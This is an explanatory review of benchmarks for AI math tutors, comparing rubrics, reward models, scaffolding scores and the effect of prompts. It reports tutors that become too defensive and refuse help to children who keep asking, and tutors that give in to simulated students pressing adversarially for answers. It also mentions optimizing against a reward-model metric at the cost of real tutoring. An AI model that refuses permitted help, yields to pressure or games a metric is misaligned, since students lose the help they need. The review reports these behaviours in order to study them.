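Human ratings are slow to collect and apply only to the replies that people rated. Macina and colleagues wanted a score that anyone could calculate for a new model, so they trained a program to do the rating. Their benchmark, MathTutorBench, has seven tasks. Two test mathematics (solving word problems and breaking a solution into guiding questions), and three test whether a model can judge, locate and correct a student's mistake. In the last two, the model writes the tutor's next message. One gives it a brief instruction to respond like an experienced, caring teacher, and the other gives it detailed instructions to nudge the student, ask guiding questions and avoid overwhelming them. Both tasks use 1,150 short dialogues and 327 longer ones.

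The rater is a reward model, a small language model that outputs a number for each reply. It learned from about 8,100 pairs of replies, each with a better and a worse one. Many pairs came from MRBench, where the better reply was the one with more of the desired labels. Others came from MathDial, where teachers' attempts to probe a student's understanding counted as better and replies containing parts of the solution as worse. Training reduces this quantity:

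loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m)

Here r is the reward model's score, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and m is an optional margin for pairs that differ greatly in quality. With no margin, scores of 2 for the better reply and 0.5 for the worse give a loss of 0.2. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.7, and training raises the better reply's score relative to the worse one's.

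Macina and colleagues tested the reward model on 482 Bridge conversations it had not seen, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's improved version. The model scored the expert's version higher in 84 percent of them, while general-purpose reward models did only slightly better than chance. But Maurya and colleagues describe the Bridge novices' replies as generally short and vague, such as "this is a good try". Such replies are fairly easy to tell from an expert's, so the model's accuracy would probably be lower than 84 percent when comparing two competent tutors.

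A model's win rate is the share of its replies that the reward model scores above the human teacher's. Win rates had little to do with skill at mathematics. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved only 60 percent of the word problems but had a win rate of 64 percent, the same as LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which solved far more. Instructions sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o's win rate rose from 50 percent with the brief instruction to 82 percent with the detailed one.

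Results from 2026 show the same pattern. *OmniEdu* (2026), which introduces a family of models for education, reports win rates with the brief instruction of 6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 20 percent for a base model with 4 billion parameters. *Sherpa* (2026) describes a way of training models to adapt their teaching. Before the training, its model had a win rate of 33 percent with the brief instruction and 74 percent with the detailed one. After the training, the rates were 72 and 90 percent. So a very low win rate may mean only that a model explains by default and nobody has told it to do otherwise.

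High win rates can also be misleading. Macina and colleagues warn that developers could optimize for the reward model and end up with worse tutoring. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a case where optimizing a pedagogical metric did degrade a tutor.

### TutorBench

Scale AI's benchmark instead uses a separate rubric for every conversation. In their paper, also called *TutorBench*, Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025) explain that subject experts wrote an ideal reply to each of 1,490 conversations and turned it into 3 to 39 criteria that a reply either meets or fails, for a total of 15,220 criteria. The tutor must clear up a student's confusion about an explanation in some conversations, assess a piece of work in others, and give a hint in the rest. More than half of the conversations include an image.

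Important criteria have a weight of 5 and others a weight of 1. Serious faults, such as giving the answer when the task was to give a hint, have a weight of −5. The score is the total weight of the criteria that apply to the reply, divided by the total of the positive weights. A rubric for the 2/5 might have these four criteria:

- says that the child added the denominators (5)
- gives the child something to try (5)
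- is encouraging (1)
- states that the answer is 5/6 (−5)

A reply that does the first three and doesn't give the answer scores 11/11, or 100 percent. If it adds "so it's 5/6", it scores 6/11, or 55 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the original comparison with 55.65 percent, and GPT-5 scored 55.33 percent. Siegel's announcement swapped the two. Models did worst at adapting an explanation to a student's confusion, with an average of 47 percent. They met only a third of the criteria that called for an example or analogy.

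Muse Spark now leads Scale AI's leaderboard with 68.55 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.62 percent. Apart from Muse Spark, newer models have made little progress, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52.99 percent, scores below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models seem unlikely to be worse at almost everything a tutor does, so the scores may partly reflect how fully a model answers by default. The leaderboard doesn't include the newest models of late 2026.

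TutorBench covers physics, chemistry, biology, statistics, calculus and computer science at high school level, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a tutor would work for third graders. The method would transfer well to younger children, though. A teacher who writes five criteria for one child's mistake can include requirements that no general rubric covers, such as "doesn't use the word *denominator*".

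### How models' replies differ from experts'

Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, looked for features of replies that are associated with high ratings. They used 2,444 replies to 296 conversations, written by the seven models in MRBench and by expert and novice tutors. For quality, they added up scores on four of the dimensions (identification, location, guidance and actionability), with 2 points for "yes" and 1 for "to some extent". They could compare replies to the same mistake because every tutor answered the same students.

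The larger models came close to the experts on average, but their replies were longer, more polite and less readable. The models were also less likely to press students to check an answer or explain their reasoning.

Replies that pressed for accuracy or reasoning tended to get higher ratings, as did replies with a more varied vocabulary. Polite replies tended to get lower ratings, as did replies that scored high on "agency", a measure of words about intention and action. Empty cheerfulness probably explains much of this second result, so it isn't a reason to make tutors rude. For example, the reply with the highest agency score was "Great job on your progress; let's tackle the next challenge together!", which would be useless to a child who has just made a mistake.

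Programs measured most of these features, and some did so poorly. The researchers checked each program on the 25 replies it scored highest and the 25 it scored lowest. The program that measured pressing for accuracy ranked a reply that had the feature above one that didn't only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the finding about that feature is shaky.

Readability had no detectable relationship with quality ratings. The raters were adults who could read every reply, so a reply too difficult for a second grader to read lost no points for it.

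### Training a tutor on the same criteria

If a rubric captures good tutoring, training a model to satisfy it should produce a better tutor. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* tries this in two stages. In the first, a small model learns to imitate about 200,000 tutor replies, most of them from synthetic dialogues. In the second, it learns to prefer the better reply in each of 29,390 pairs. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to each mistake, and GPT-4.1 then worsened one aspect of it, for example by adding a factual error, missing the misconception or revealing the answer.

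When the researchers read the pairs, they found that replies with "spoiled" clarity were often just paraphrases, so they gave those pairs half weight. The trained model also kept copying numbers wrongly. Adding 20,000 pairs with altered numbers raised the share of its replies that were factually correct from 60 to 70 percent.

Ten people, from master's students to professors in language technology, then compared replies to 35 conversations. They preferred the trained 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-5 in 19 of the 35 cases (54.3 percent), mostly because GPT-5 gave away the answer. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 38 to 70 percent, so the two models could easily be equally good. The first stage of training had a clearer benefit, as raters preferred the model after that stage to the untrained model in 68 percent of cases. They preferred the model after the second stage to the model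 after the first in only 35 percent of cases, though they could also rate two replies as equally good or bad.

The same models compare very differently on accuracy. When the student was wrong, 57 percent of the trained model's replies were free of factual errors, compared with 97 percent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 checked the replies and may have rated its own too favorably, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 40-point gap. A child would often be better off with a tutor that says too much than with one that asks a well-judged question but gets the numbers wrong.

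### Whether giving the answer is always bad

In MRBench, revealing the final answer always counts against a reply. Maurya and colleagues reason that students learn more when they take an active part, and that the mistakes in these short conversations come early enough for a tutor to try a hint first. This is sensible for those conversations but less convincing for a child who has already had four hints. A rule about single replies can't settle how long a tutor should withhold the answer.

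Withholding the answer also doesn't show that a tutor teaches well. Phi-3 and Llama-3.1-8B withheld it equally often, but Llama's replies gave proper guidance more than twice as often. The novices withheld it in 80 percent of their 60 replies, but only one of the 60 made clear what the student should do next.

The rule against giving away the answer is hardest to follow with younger children, whose problems often have a single step. GPT-4 gave away the answer in 74 percent of the elementary-school conversations and 34 percent of the middle-school ones. Expert teachers withheld it about 90 percent of the time in both. The raters' guide gives a good example, in which a student says that 5 × 6 is 50 and the tutor replies that 5 × 10 is 50, so 5 × 6 must be something else.

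Benchmarks differ on what counts as giving away the answer. MRBench counts only the final answer, so a tutor could write "3/6 + 2/6, now add them" and pass, although the child has only 3 + 2 left to do. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests whether tutors treat different groups of students fairly, is much stricter. Its grader must mark a reply as leaking the answer if it names the key concept, supplies a link in the reasoning or gives a hint that leaves only one possible next thought, and must assume a leak when in doubt. Under these rules, "Halves and thirds are different-sized pieces" would fail, while "Try again" would pass.

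TutorBench handles this better because it penalizes giving the answer only where the expert who wrote the rubric chose to apply that penalty. An evaluator of a K-8 tutor can do the same by marking whether giving the answer is acceptable at that point in each test conversation.

### Adding up the dimensions

Developers need a single number to rank tutors or train them, so many evaluations add up the dimensions. Consider two replies to the child who wrote 2/5:

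- "Good start! But you added the bottoms, and we need sixths: 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. Now copy that out."
- "How did you get the 5?"

The first reply passes seven of MRBench's eight dimensions and fails only one, because it reveals the answer. The second would pass four or five, because it gives no guidance, has a neutral tone and only hints at a mistake. But the second reply is better if the tutor doesn't yet know why the child wrote 2/5.

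*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) ranked replies by a weighted sum of their scores on MRBench's dimensions, then asked people which replies they preferred. In one case, people chose a reply that gave the student scaffolding over one that scored higher for identifying and locating the mistake. The researchers concluded that no set of weights would match people's choices perfectly, partly because the guidance and actionability labels don't distinguish scaffolding from a detailed explanation.

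Adding up scores can still be useful. When the June 2026 researchers added up scores on four dimensions and gave zero to any reply with a factual error, the resulting rankings agreed with human choices with a kappa of 0.44 or 0.52, depending on the grader, compared with 0.55 between the people themselves. Macina and colleagues combined criteria in one reward model partly because training a separate classifier for each criterion and adding up the results worked less well. They probably had too few labeled examples of each criterion.

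Maurya and colleagues told their annotators to rate each dimension independently, even though they knew that the dimensions affect one another. Otherwise a rater who disliked a reply for revealing the answer might mark it down on everything else. Separate ratings also show a developer what to fix. Adding the ratings together causes trouble, because a friendly tone can then make up for a false statement. An evaluator can avoid the worst of this by requiring every reply to be mathematically correct and reporting the other dimensions separately.

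### Judging a reply without its consequences

All three benchmarks grade a single message and do not measure what the student does next. The designers accept this mainly because it takes few resources and is repeatable. Maurya and colleagues list it as a limitation and want future work to rate whole conversations. Macina and colleagues see their scores only as a first filter before studies with learners.

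This grading puts tutors that work in small steps at a disadvantage. In a test by Scale AI's researchers, OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT designed for learning, scored 47 percent on TutorBench, while plain GPT-5 scored 55 percent. Study mode often gave part of an explanation and ended with a question to the student, so it had met few of the criteria when grading stopped. Some of its failures were real, including one where it called a wrong solution solid. But a tutor that covers the remaining points after the child answers gets the same low score as one that never covers them.

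A high score can be equally misleading. One automatic grader gave SocraticLM, an older tutoring model in the June 2026 comparison, 92 percent for actionability because its general questions always gave the student something to answer. But it clearly identified the student's mistake in about 5 percent of replies, so a child could answer its questions and still make the same mistake, such as adding denominators.

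Little is known about whether highly rated replies lead to more learning. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) compared how much scaffolding students in a course got from a general-purpose assistant with their results in three exams. Prior achievement and the students' behavior in the chats accounted for 12 to 30 percent of the differences in scores. Scaffolding accounted for only another 1 or 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against scaffolding, because more than 95 percent of the assistant's replies explained or solved the problem, leaving little scaffolding to study. The students were also older than K-8 students.

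### Rating replies to a six-year-old

Suppose a first grader says that 8 + 5 is 12. A good reply might be "Nearly! Put out 8 counters and 5 more. How many now?"

Some of MRBench's dimensions work well for young children. A rater can check whether the reply recognizes the mistake, fits what the child said and makes the next action clear. The action also has to be one the child can do, such as counting, pointing or drawing. Rating mistake location makes little sense when a six-year-old just says "12", because the child has shown no steps. The definition of guidance needs to cover more than written explanations and hints, because the tutor explains mostly with counters.

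Human-likeness is a more doubtful criterion. Maurya and colleagues include it because students should feel a connection with their tutor, but young children already trust machines readily, and a tutor that passes for a person could make this worse. It is reasonable to aim for a natural voice, but not for a tutor that seems human.

MathTutorBench's reward model suits older students better because it favors questions that probe a student's understanding, and these work best with a child who can explain their reasoning. Many six-year-olds will answer "Why did you get 12?" with "because I counted". TutorBench's rubrics are written for teenagers who read easily, but some of its criteria cover whether a reply suits the student's level, and a first-grade teacher could write similar ones.

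None of the three sets a limit on length or reading level, and Abdulsalam and Aroyehun's result suggests that adult raters won't apply one unless asked. Raters for this age group should hear the reply read aloud once, as the child would, and then say what it asks them to do. If the reply contains two requests or more than about 15 words, a six-year-old may forget the beginning before hearing the end.

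## Testing whether the tutor gives the right amount of help

Suppose two children write "I'm stuck" about 1/2 + 1/3. One has just read the problem, and the other has already tried to use four hints. "What have you tried so far?" is a good reply to the first child but a poor one to the second. A benchmark that always rewards withholding the answer would give the tutor full marks for sending this reply to either child.

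Most benchmarks have a fixed preference of this kind. MRBench, MathTutorBench's reward model and TutorBench's hint tasks all favor replies that withhold the answer. *EduFair-Bench* counts a worked example as a leak if it has the same structure as the student's problem, although a stuck child may need one. These rules penalize tutors that tell too much, but a tutor could satisfy them by answering every message with a question.

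### What a ban on answers produces

A simple instruction can stop an AI tutor from giving any answers, even when a student is stuck. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) took 150 moments at which college chemistry students were stuck and had GPT-5.6 write the next reply. When told only to act as a tutor, it answered directly in 51 percent of replies. When also told to guide the student and not give the answer, it asked a follow-up question every time and never gave even part of an answer.

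The tutor the students actually used had much more detailed instructions, including one to make its hints increasingly specific. Its replies to the same 150 moments contained 51 combinations of moves (such as a hint plus a question), compared with 3 for the tutor with the simple ban. Some of this difference may come from the model, because the students' tutor ran on the older GPT-4o.

In the logs of 1,260 real sessions, the tutor's questions seemed to help most when students first got stuck and less with every further turn, while addressing the student's error became relatively more useful. Students' next message was fully correct 40 percent of the time when they first got stuck, but only 19 percent of the time by the sixth stuck message in a row. After a scripted question failed, asking another led to a correct answer in 28 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent when the tutor addressed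 the error instead. The tutor switched to the error in only 88 cases, so the difference is barely larger than chance would produce, and the students who got corrections may have differed from the rest. College students may also put up with more questions than a nine-year-old would.

### How TutorMoments works

TutorMoments, the framework behind *When Help is Unhelpful*, starts from teachers' views of what a tutor should do at each moment. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and its partners released it in August 2026.

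Zhang and colleagues collected 462 transcripts of online one-to-one tutoring sessions, almost all in math. The sessions involved 198 US students in grades 2 to 7 and 173 human tutors. Most of the students attend schools that serve many low-income families. The tutors were trained volunteers or college students in a work-study program. Sessions averaged 54 minutes and 384 turns, and the transcripts include descriptions of what appeared on the shared whiteboard.

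Twenty-seven experienced math teachers read 122 of these transcripts and marked 1,536 moments when the tutor scaffolded or pushed for rigor, or should have. On average, 3.5 teachers described each moment in their own words, covering the situation, what the tutor did and how well it worked. In one case, a student said they could do a new problem without help, but the tutor walked them through every step anyway. A teacher called this over-scaffolding and said it kept the tutor from seeing what the student understood.

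A language model turned these descriptions into labels, and each moment was given the majority label. This produced 738 scaffolding moments and 260 rigor moments. The test uses all 260 rigor moments and 260 randomly chosen scaffolding moments, for a total of 520.

The teachers also chose a cut point for each moment, always just after a student's message. In a replay, the tested model reads the transcript up to the cut point and writes three messages, with two replies from a simulated student in between. In an example from Ai2's announcement, *TutorMoments* (2026), a tutor asked what 4/4 means and the student said "Four fourths." The human tutor then explained that the same number over the same number equals 1. The model instead described a pizza cut into four pieces and asked what you have if you have all four.

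Claude Opus 4.6 plays the student. It gets a description of how the real child behaved and the child's whole transcript, including the part after the cut point. This is meant to make it keep the child's misconceptions, but it still learned too easily, so the scores cover only the tutor's messages.

### Three scores

A scoring program decides whether the tutor scaffolded, whether it pushed for rigor, and whether it over-scaffolded. Let M_S be the set of scaffolding moments, M_R the set of rigor moments, and M_K all of them together. The scores are:

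Appropriate scaffolding: S = (1/|M_S|) × Σ s_m

Appropriate rigor: R = (1/|M_R|) × Σ r_m

Avoids over-scaffolding: O = (1/|M_K|) × Σ o_m

For each moment m, s_m is 1 if the tutor scaffolds without over-scaffolding, r_m is 1 if it pushes for rigor without over-scaffolding, and o_m is 1 if it does not over-scaffold. Each is 0 otherwise. Each score is the share of moments that the tutor handled appropriately.

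A tutor that over-scaffolds in a replay gets no credit for anything else it does there. For example, if it explains at length why 4/4 is 1 to a child who already knows, and then asks the child to justify it, it gets no credit for the push for rigor. A low R can therefore mean that a tutor seldom pushed, or that it pushed but also did too much of the child's work. A tutor loses no credit for mixing ordinary scaffolding with a push, because a good tutor may try a harder question and then return to scaffolding.

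### How much the prompt changed

Zhang and colleagues ran each of seven models with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The detailed prompt described the choice between support and rigor, called over-scaffolding the most common failure in tutoring, and told the model to avoid it. The table gives the percentage of suitable moments each tutor handled appropriately, first with the plain prompt and then with the detailed one.

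| Tutor | Scaffolding | Rigor | Avoids over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5 → 85.8 | 20.8 → 83.1 | 46.2 → 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 → 83.1 | 8.5 → 79.2 | 43.7 → 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 → 89.6 | 22.3 → 71.2 | 54.6 → 85.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3 → 88.5 | 15.8 → 64.6 | 59.8 → 81.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9 → 77.3 | 4.6 → 53.1 | 17.3 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5 → 71.2 | 8.8 → 49.2 | 37.9 → 62.3 |
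| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1 → 73.8 | 2.3 → 40.4 | 18.8 → 59.8 |
| Human tutors | 45.8 | 18.2 | 49.6 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 pushed for rigor appropriately in only 12 of 260 moments and over-scaffolded (gave too much help) in 83 percent of all replays. The detailed prompt cut this to 34 percent. Even GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest model, did better on rigor with the detailed prompt than any model did with the plain one. A developer with a small budget may gain more from rewriting the prompt than from paying for a larger model.

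With 260 moments of each kind, a gap of less than about 7 points in the table could be chance, so the test can't show which of the two Claude models is better on rigor. The ranking also depends on how the two kinds of moment are weighted. With equal weights, Claude Opus 4.8 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4 points, but teachers found almost three times as many scaffolding moments as rigor moments. If the scores are weighted in that proportion, the two models tie at 85 percent.

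The human tutors' 18.2 percent on rigor is not evidence that AI tutors are better than people. The teachers looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so they were more likely to choose moments when the human tutors had made mistakes. The models started fresh at the same points. The human tutors also spoke in short turns (the average across tutors and students was under ten words), and the scorer looked at only five turns after the cut point. A model can fit a hint, an explanation and a question into one message. To compare people and models fairly, researchers would have to pick moments at random and give both the same amount of time.

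### Whether the tutor adapts

A tutor could get high scores for both scaffolding and rigor by treating every child the same way, giving a small hint and asking "How do you know?" every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how much a tutor's mix of moves changes between the two kinds of moment.

They sorted tutors' actions into 13 categories, such as explaining, giving hints, asking for a justification and letting the student work alone. Then they calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another:

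D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i))

Here P(i) is the share of category i among the tutor's actions in one kind of moment, and Q(i) is its share in the other. If the shares are identical, the divergence is 0. Suppose a tutor asks for a justification in 40 percent of its actions in rigor moments and 10 percent in scaffolding moments, and all its other actions form one category. With natural logarithms, D(rigor‖scaffolding) is 0.4 × log 4 + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.23, so Zhang and colleagues report both directions.

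Human tutors had a divergence of about 0.18 in both directions, and so did Claude Opus 4.8 with either prompt. The detailed prompt quadrupled Opus's rigor score but hardly changed how much it adapted, so it probably began to push more in every kind of moment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same rigor score with the detailed prompt, but its divergence rose from about 0.14 to between 0.31 and 0.35. GPT-5.5's divergence rose from 0.05 to about 0.12, still below the human tutors' level.

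A tutor that gave hints to confident children and hard questions to confused ones would have a high divergence too, so the measure is useful only alongside the other scores. Chance differences also push the divergence above zero, and Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error.

The categories also show that the improvement was narrow. With the detailed prompt, requests for a justification were 2.8 to 5.1 times as common from the models as from human tutors. According to Ai2, human tutors were much more likely to let the student work independently. A child who has just solved ten sums correctly may benefit more from a harder sum and time to work on it alone than from another request to explain.

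### How far to trust the scores

The scorer is also a language model. Zhang and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.8 in their main text but version 4.6 in their list of settings. The model is given what the teachers thought the moment called for, writes a short description of what the tutor did, and breaks this into separate actions. A classifier then marks whether the actions include scaffolding or a push for rigor. Another step searches for phrases that suggest too much help, such as a remark that the tutor did most of the thinking.

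On transcripts of human tutors, the scorer's labels matched the teachers' well for scaffolding, with an F1 of 0.93. For rigor, the F1 was only 0.64. The scorer found 55 percent of the pushes teachers had described, and teachers had also seen 76 percent of the pushes it reported. For over-scaffolding, the F1 was 0.70 when a single teacher's complaint was enough to count.

Missed pushes alone can't explain GPT-5.5's score of 4.6 percent, because correcting for them would raise it to only about 8 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's 83.1 percent is harder to interpret, because a scorer that finds 55 percent of real pushes could not give any tutor a score that high. The scorer must therefore work differently on the models' messages than on human speech. Perhaps pushes like "Explain how you got that" are easy to recognize. But the scorer may also count messages that aren't pushes, and it may be biased toward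 the style of the two tutors from its own model family. Teachers could settle this by scoring a sample of the replays.

The teachers didn't always agree either. When several of them commented on whether a moment called for scaffolding, they all agreed 68 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for rigor. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some teachers were judging different points within the same moment. Experienced teachers can also reasonably disagree, and when a two-to-one vote decides the answer, a tutor that does what the third teacher wanted gets no credit. An evaluator could report results for the unanimous moments separately and hold tutors to a higher standard on them.

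The detailed prompt creates a different problem because it describes what the models are scored on. The models did change their behavior, and a developer could put the same instructions in a product. But the gains show that the models can follow a description of good tutoring, not that they can judge a child's needs well. The gains would be more convincing if teachers compared replays from both prompts, without knowing which prompt produced each, and preferred those from the detailed one.

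Zhang and colleagues have not yet examined whether tutors that score higher on TutorMoments teach real students more. A trial by Bastani and colleagues gives some reason to expect that they do, because a chatbot that gave hints avoided most of the harm done by one that gave answers. But the students in that trial were in high school, and TutorMoments rewards much more than withholding answers. It also covers only moments that teachers picked, so a tutor could score well and still handle the rest of a session badly.

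Ai2 calls the August version a preview and plans a better scorer and a larger dataset that is not limited to text. A benchmark from October, *SIT-Eval* (2026), is more scripted. A simulated math student gets a set action to perform at each turn, and a judge checks the tutor's reply against the teaching rules for that situation. If the student fails to perform the action, the judge gives no verdict. This is sensible, because a tutor can't show that it handles confusion well if the student was never confused. The designers also instructed a "bad" tutor to break the rule in question, and an evaluator can use such a tutor to check that the judge detects the violation.

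### Response time

In the TutorMoments replays, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 took more than 10 seconds on average to finish a message, which Zhang and colleagues think may be too slow for a real product. With the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average of the scaffolding and rigor scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came third, just behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues note that the faster models have the most room to improve.

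A seven-year-old who waits ten seconds for a reply may type the question again or walk away. The ten seconds are measured to the end of the message, so a product that displays words as they arrive would feel faster. But a model that reasons first may still show nothing for several seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 ran with a very high reasoning setting. A developer who lowers the setting to save time should repeat the whole test, because the published scores may no longer apply.

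### Students who only want the answer

Students often press for the answer, and a tutor that holds back at first may give in later. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them open-weight, and found that the rate of pedagogical failures rose from 17.7 percent in single replies to 77.8 percent in longer conversations. The researchers wrote the conversations to lead the tutor step by step toward a failure, so these are not the rates a school should expect in ordinary use.

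Simulated students can be too cooperative, which makes tutors look better at withholding answers than they are. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave tutors 240 grade-school word problems with their solutions and told them not to reveal the answer. Another model played a student who wanted only the answer. Given only simple instructions, the student model often dropped the role and solved the problem itself. This happened in 61 to 75 percent of conversations when the tutors were three general-purpose open models, and those tutors revealed the answer in only 4 to 14 percent. After the researchers trained the student model to keep pressing, the same tutors revealed the answer in 34 to 82 percent of conversations.

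GPT-5 revealed the answer in only 4.58 percent of cases against the trained student, though in one conversation it narrowed the answer to between 9 and 11, which left little to work out. Size alone didn't make the open models better at withholding the answer, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 revealed it more often than the 32-billion-parameter version. The 32-billion version's rate fell from 70 to 4 percent when a second model checked each of the tutor's draft messages for the answer and had the draft rewritten if necessary.

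*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a deployed tutor in which an ordinary program, rather than the language model, limits how much help each reply can give. The program tracks what the student has done and sets the limit on a ladder with eight levels of help. The tutor met all of its targets in tests, but the students in those tests were scripted. A ladder suits this problem better than a ban because the limit can rise as a student keeps trying.

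Zhao and colleagues deliberately tested only situations in which the tutor should not reveal the answer, such as homework. A tutor that never helped anyone would get a perfect score on their test. *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also counts conversations in which the tutor became too defensive. Qwen3-8B, a small model instructed to teach by asking questions, gave in during 68 percent of math conversations when the student kept asking for the answer, and was too defensive in 4 percent. When the student applied emotional pressure, it gave in during 33 percent but was too defensive in 13 percent. Evaluators should always report both rates, because a stubborn tutor is worst for a child who is upset.

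Giving in to repeated requests may still be reasonable. When asked directly for the answer, Qwen3-8B typically withheld it for about eight turns, and a child who has struggled honestly for that long may need to see a worked solution. An evaluator can test whether the tutor takes effort into account by sending it the same message, "just tell me", from a child who hasn't yet tried 1/2 + 1/3 and from another who has made four real attempts. The tutor earns a point only if it holds back with the first child and shows the second at least one worked step. Grading the replies as a pair gives zero to a tutor that always refuses or always tells, which would get half marks if the replies were graded separately.

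## Testing fit to a persona, a student and a learning goal

A reply can be correct and offer a sensible amount of help but still be wrong for the lesson. Suppose the child who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is in a first lesson on why the pieces must be the same size. "Change both to sixths, then add" misses the goal, because the child can follow it without thinking about pieces. Two weeks later, when the class understands the idea and needs to get faster, the same reply may be fine.

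A tutor's reply fits if it keeps to the persona (the role, tone and teaching style that the developer or teacher assigned), suits the child's reading level and prior knowledge, and moves the child toward the learning goal.

### How KMP-Dialogue tests fit

KMP-Dialogue, the half of KMP-Bench that covers conversations, uses the benchmark's model-written dialogues, each cut off just before a tutor message. Shi and colleagues had a language model write instructions for that moment. These describe the tutor's persona, the student's profile and the learning objectives. They also name one or two of six teaching principles that the next message should follow:

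- challenge: set a task that makes the student think harder
- explanation: make an idea or procedure clear
- modelling: demonstrate a method for the student to copy
- practice: have the student apply what they have learned
- questioning: ask something that prompts or checks thinking
- feedback: tell the student something specific about their work

The tested tutor gets these instructions along with the conversation. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares the tutor's reply with the original message and gives a win, tie or loss on each criterion, then an overall verdict. Four general criteria apply to every reply, and each principle adds three more, so Gemini judges each reply on seven or ten of the 22 criteria.

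Under the persona criterion, the judge decides which reply more "authentically and consistently embodies" the assigned role and style. The criterion covers tone, word choice and teaching method, so a tutor told to guide with questions shouldn't lecture.

The learning goal shares a general criterion, on coherence and relevance, with five other aspects: answering the student's last message, continuing the conversation naturally, suiting the student's profile, staying on topic and noticing needs the student hasn't stated. A reply could therefore neglect the goal and still win by responding well to the last message. Some criteria for single principles also mention the goal. For example, a practice problem should serve the objectives and be hard enough to reinforce the skill without discouraging the student.

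The published scores average the four general criteria, so they don't show how often a model kept its persona or served the learning goal. A developer who runs the benchmark should keep the separate verdicts.

### Scores and faults

The table gives win rates in percent for some of the models. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table doesn't cover later ones. The combined score is the average of the general score and the mean of the six principle scores.

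| Model | Combined | General | Modelling | Explanation | Practice | Challenge | Questioning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 81.5 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 83.9 | 70.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 72.2 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 58.6 | 58.9 | 24.9 | 42.7 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 73.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.3 | 55.5 | 71.5 | 77.3 | 60.7 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
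| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 44.5 | 57.5 | 62.2 | 47.5 | 43.4 | 59.9 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.1 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 49.9 | 42.2 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 30.8 | 27.1 | 42.9 | 51.3 | 33.9 | 25.6 | 29.5 | 23.7 |

LearnLM and Qwen2.5-72B have almost the same combined score but would suit different lessons. LearnLM did well when told to challenge the student but had the lowest score in the table when told to demonstrate a method, probably because it kept guiding the student instead. Qwen2.5-72B was good at demonstrating and mediocre at questioning.

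Shi and colleagues also read the 676 replies with which DeepSeek-V3 lost the overall comparison and assigned each one a fault.

| Fault | Share of the losing replies |
|---|---|
| Flawed scaffolding: too much help, or too little | 32.5% |
| Substitution: an easier action in place of the one requested | 25.8% |
| Vague question: asking what the student wants to do instead of acting | 23.4% |
| Unsuitable problem, example or method | 11.0% |
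| Factual error | 4.8% |
| Generic or clumsy interaction | 2.4% |

These percentages are shares of faults, not of all replies. DeepSeek-V3 won 84.6 percent of its comparisons, so it lost at most 15.4 percent. Flawed scaffolding accounts for a third of those losses, or about 5 percent of all its replies, and factual errors occur in less than 1 percent of all its replies. The real fault rates could be higher, because nobody classified the faults in replies that won.

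In one case of flawed scaffolding, a student who had just solved an order-of-operations problem asked for a harder one. The tutor set (5 + 3)² ÷ 4 − 6 × 2 + 10 ÷ 5, but then listed the rules for solving it and said the answer was an integer between 0 and 10.

Some of the other verdicts are debatable. In one case, a student had to find the chance of drawing one apple and one banana from a basket of three apples, two bananas and an orange. DeepSeek-V3 used the combinations formula to count the pairs and found that 6 of 15 fit, a chance of 2/5. Shi and colleagues judged this too abstract and preferred to multiply the chances draw by draw. But the student had just used the combinations formula on an easier problem and had heard why it works, so a teacher might well have chosen it too.

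### Obeying an instruction and choosing well

Substitution and vague questions make up almost half of the faults. In both, the tutor didn't follow the instructions, which isn't always bad teaching.

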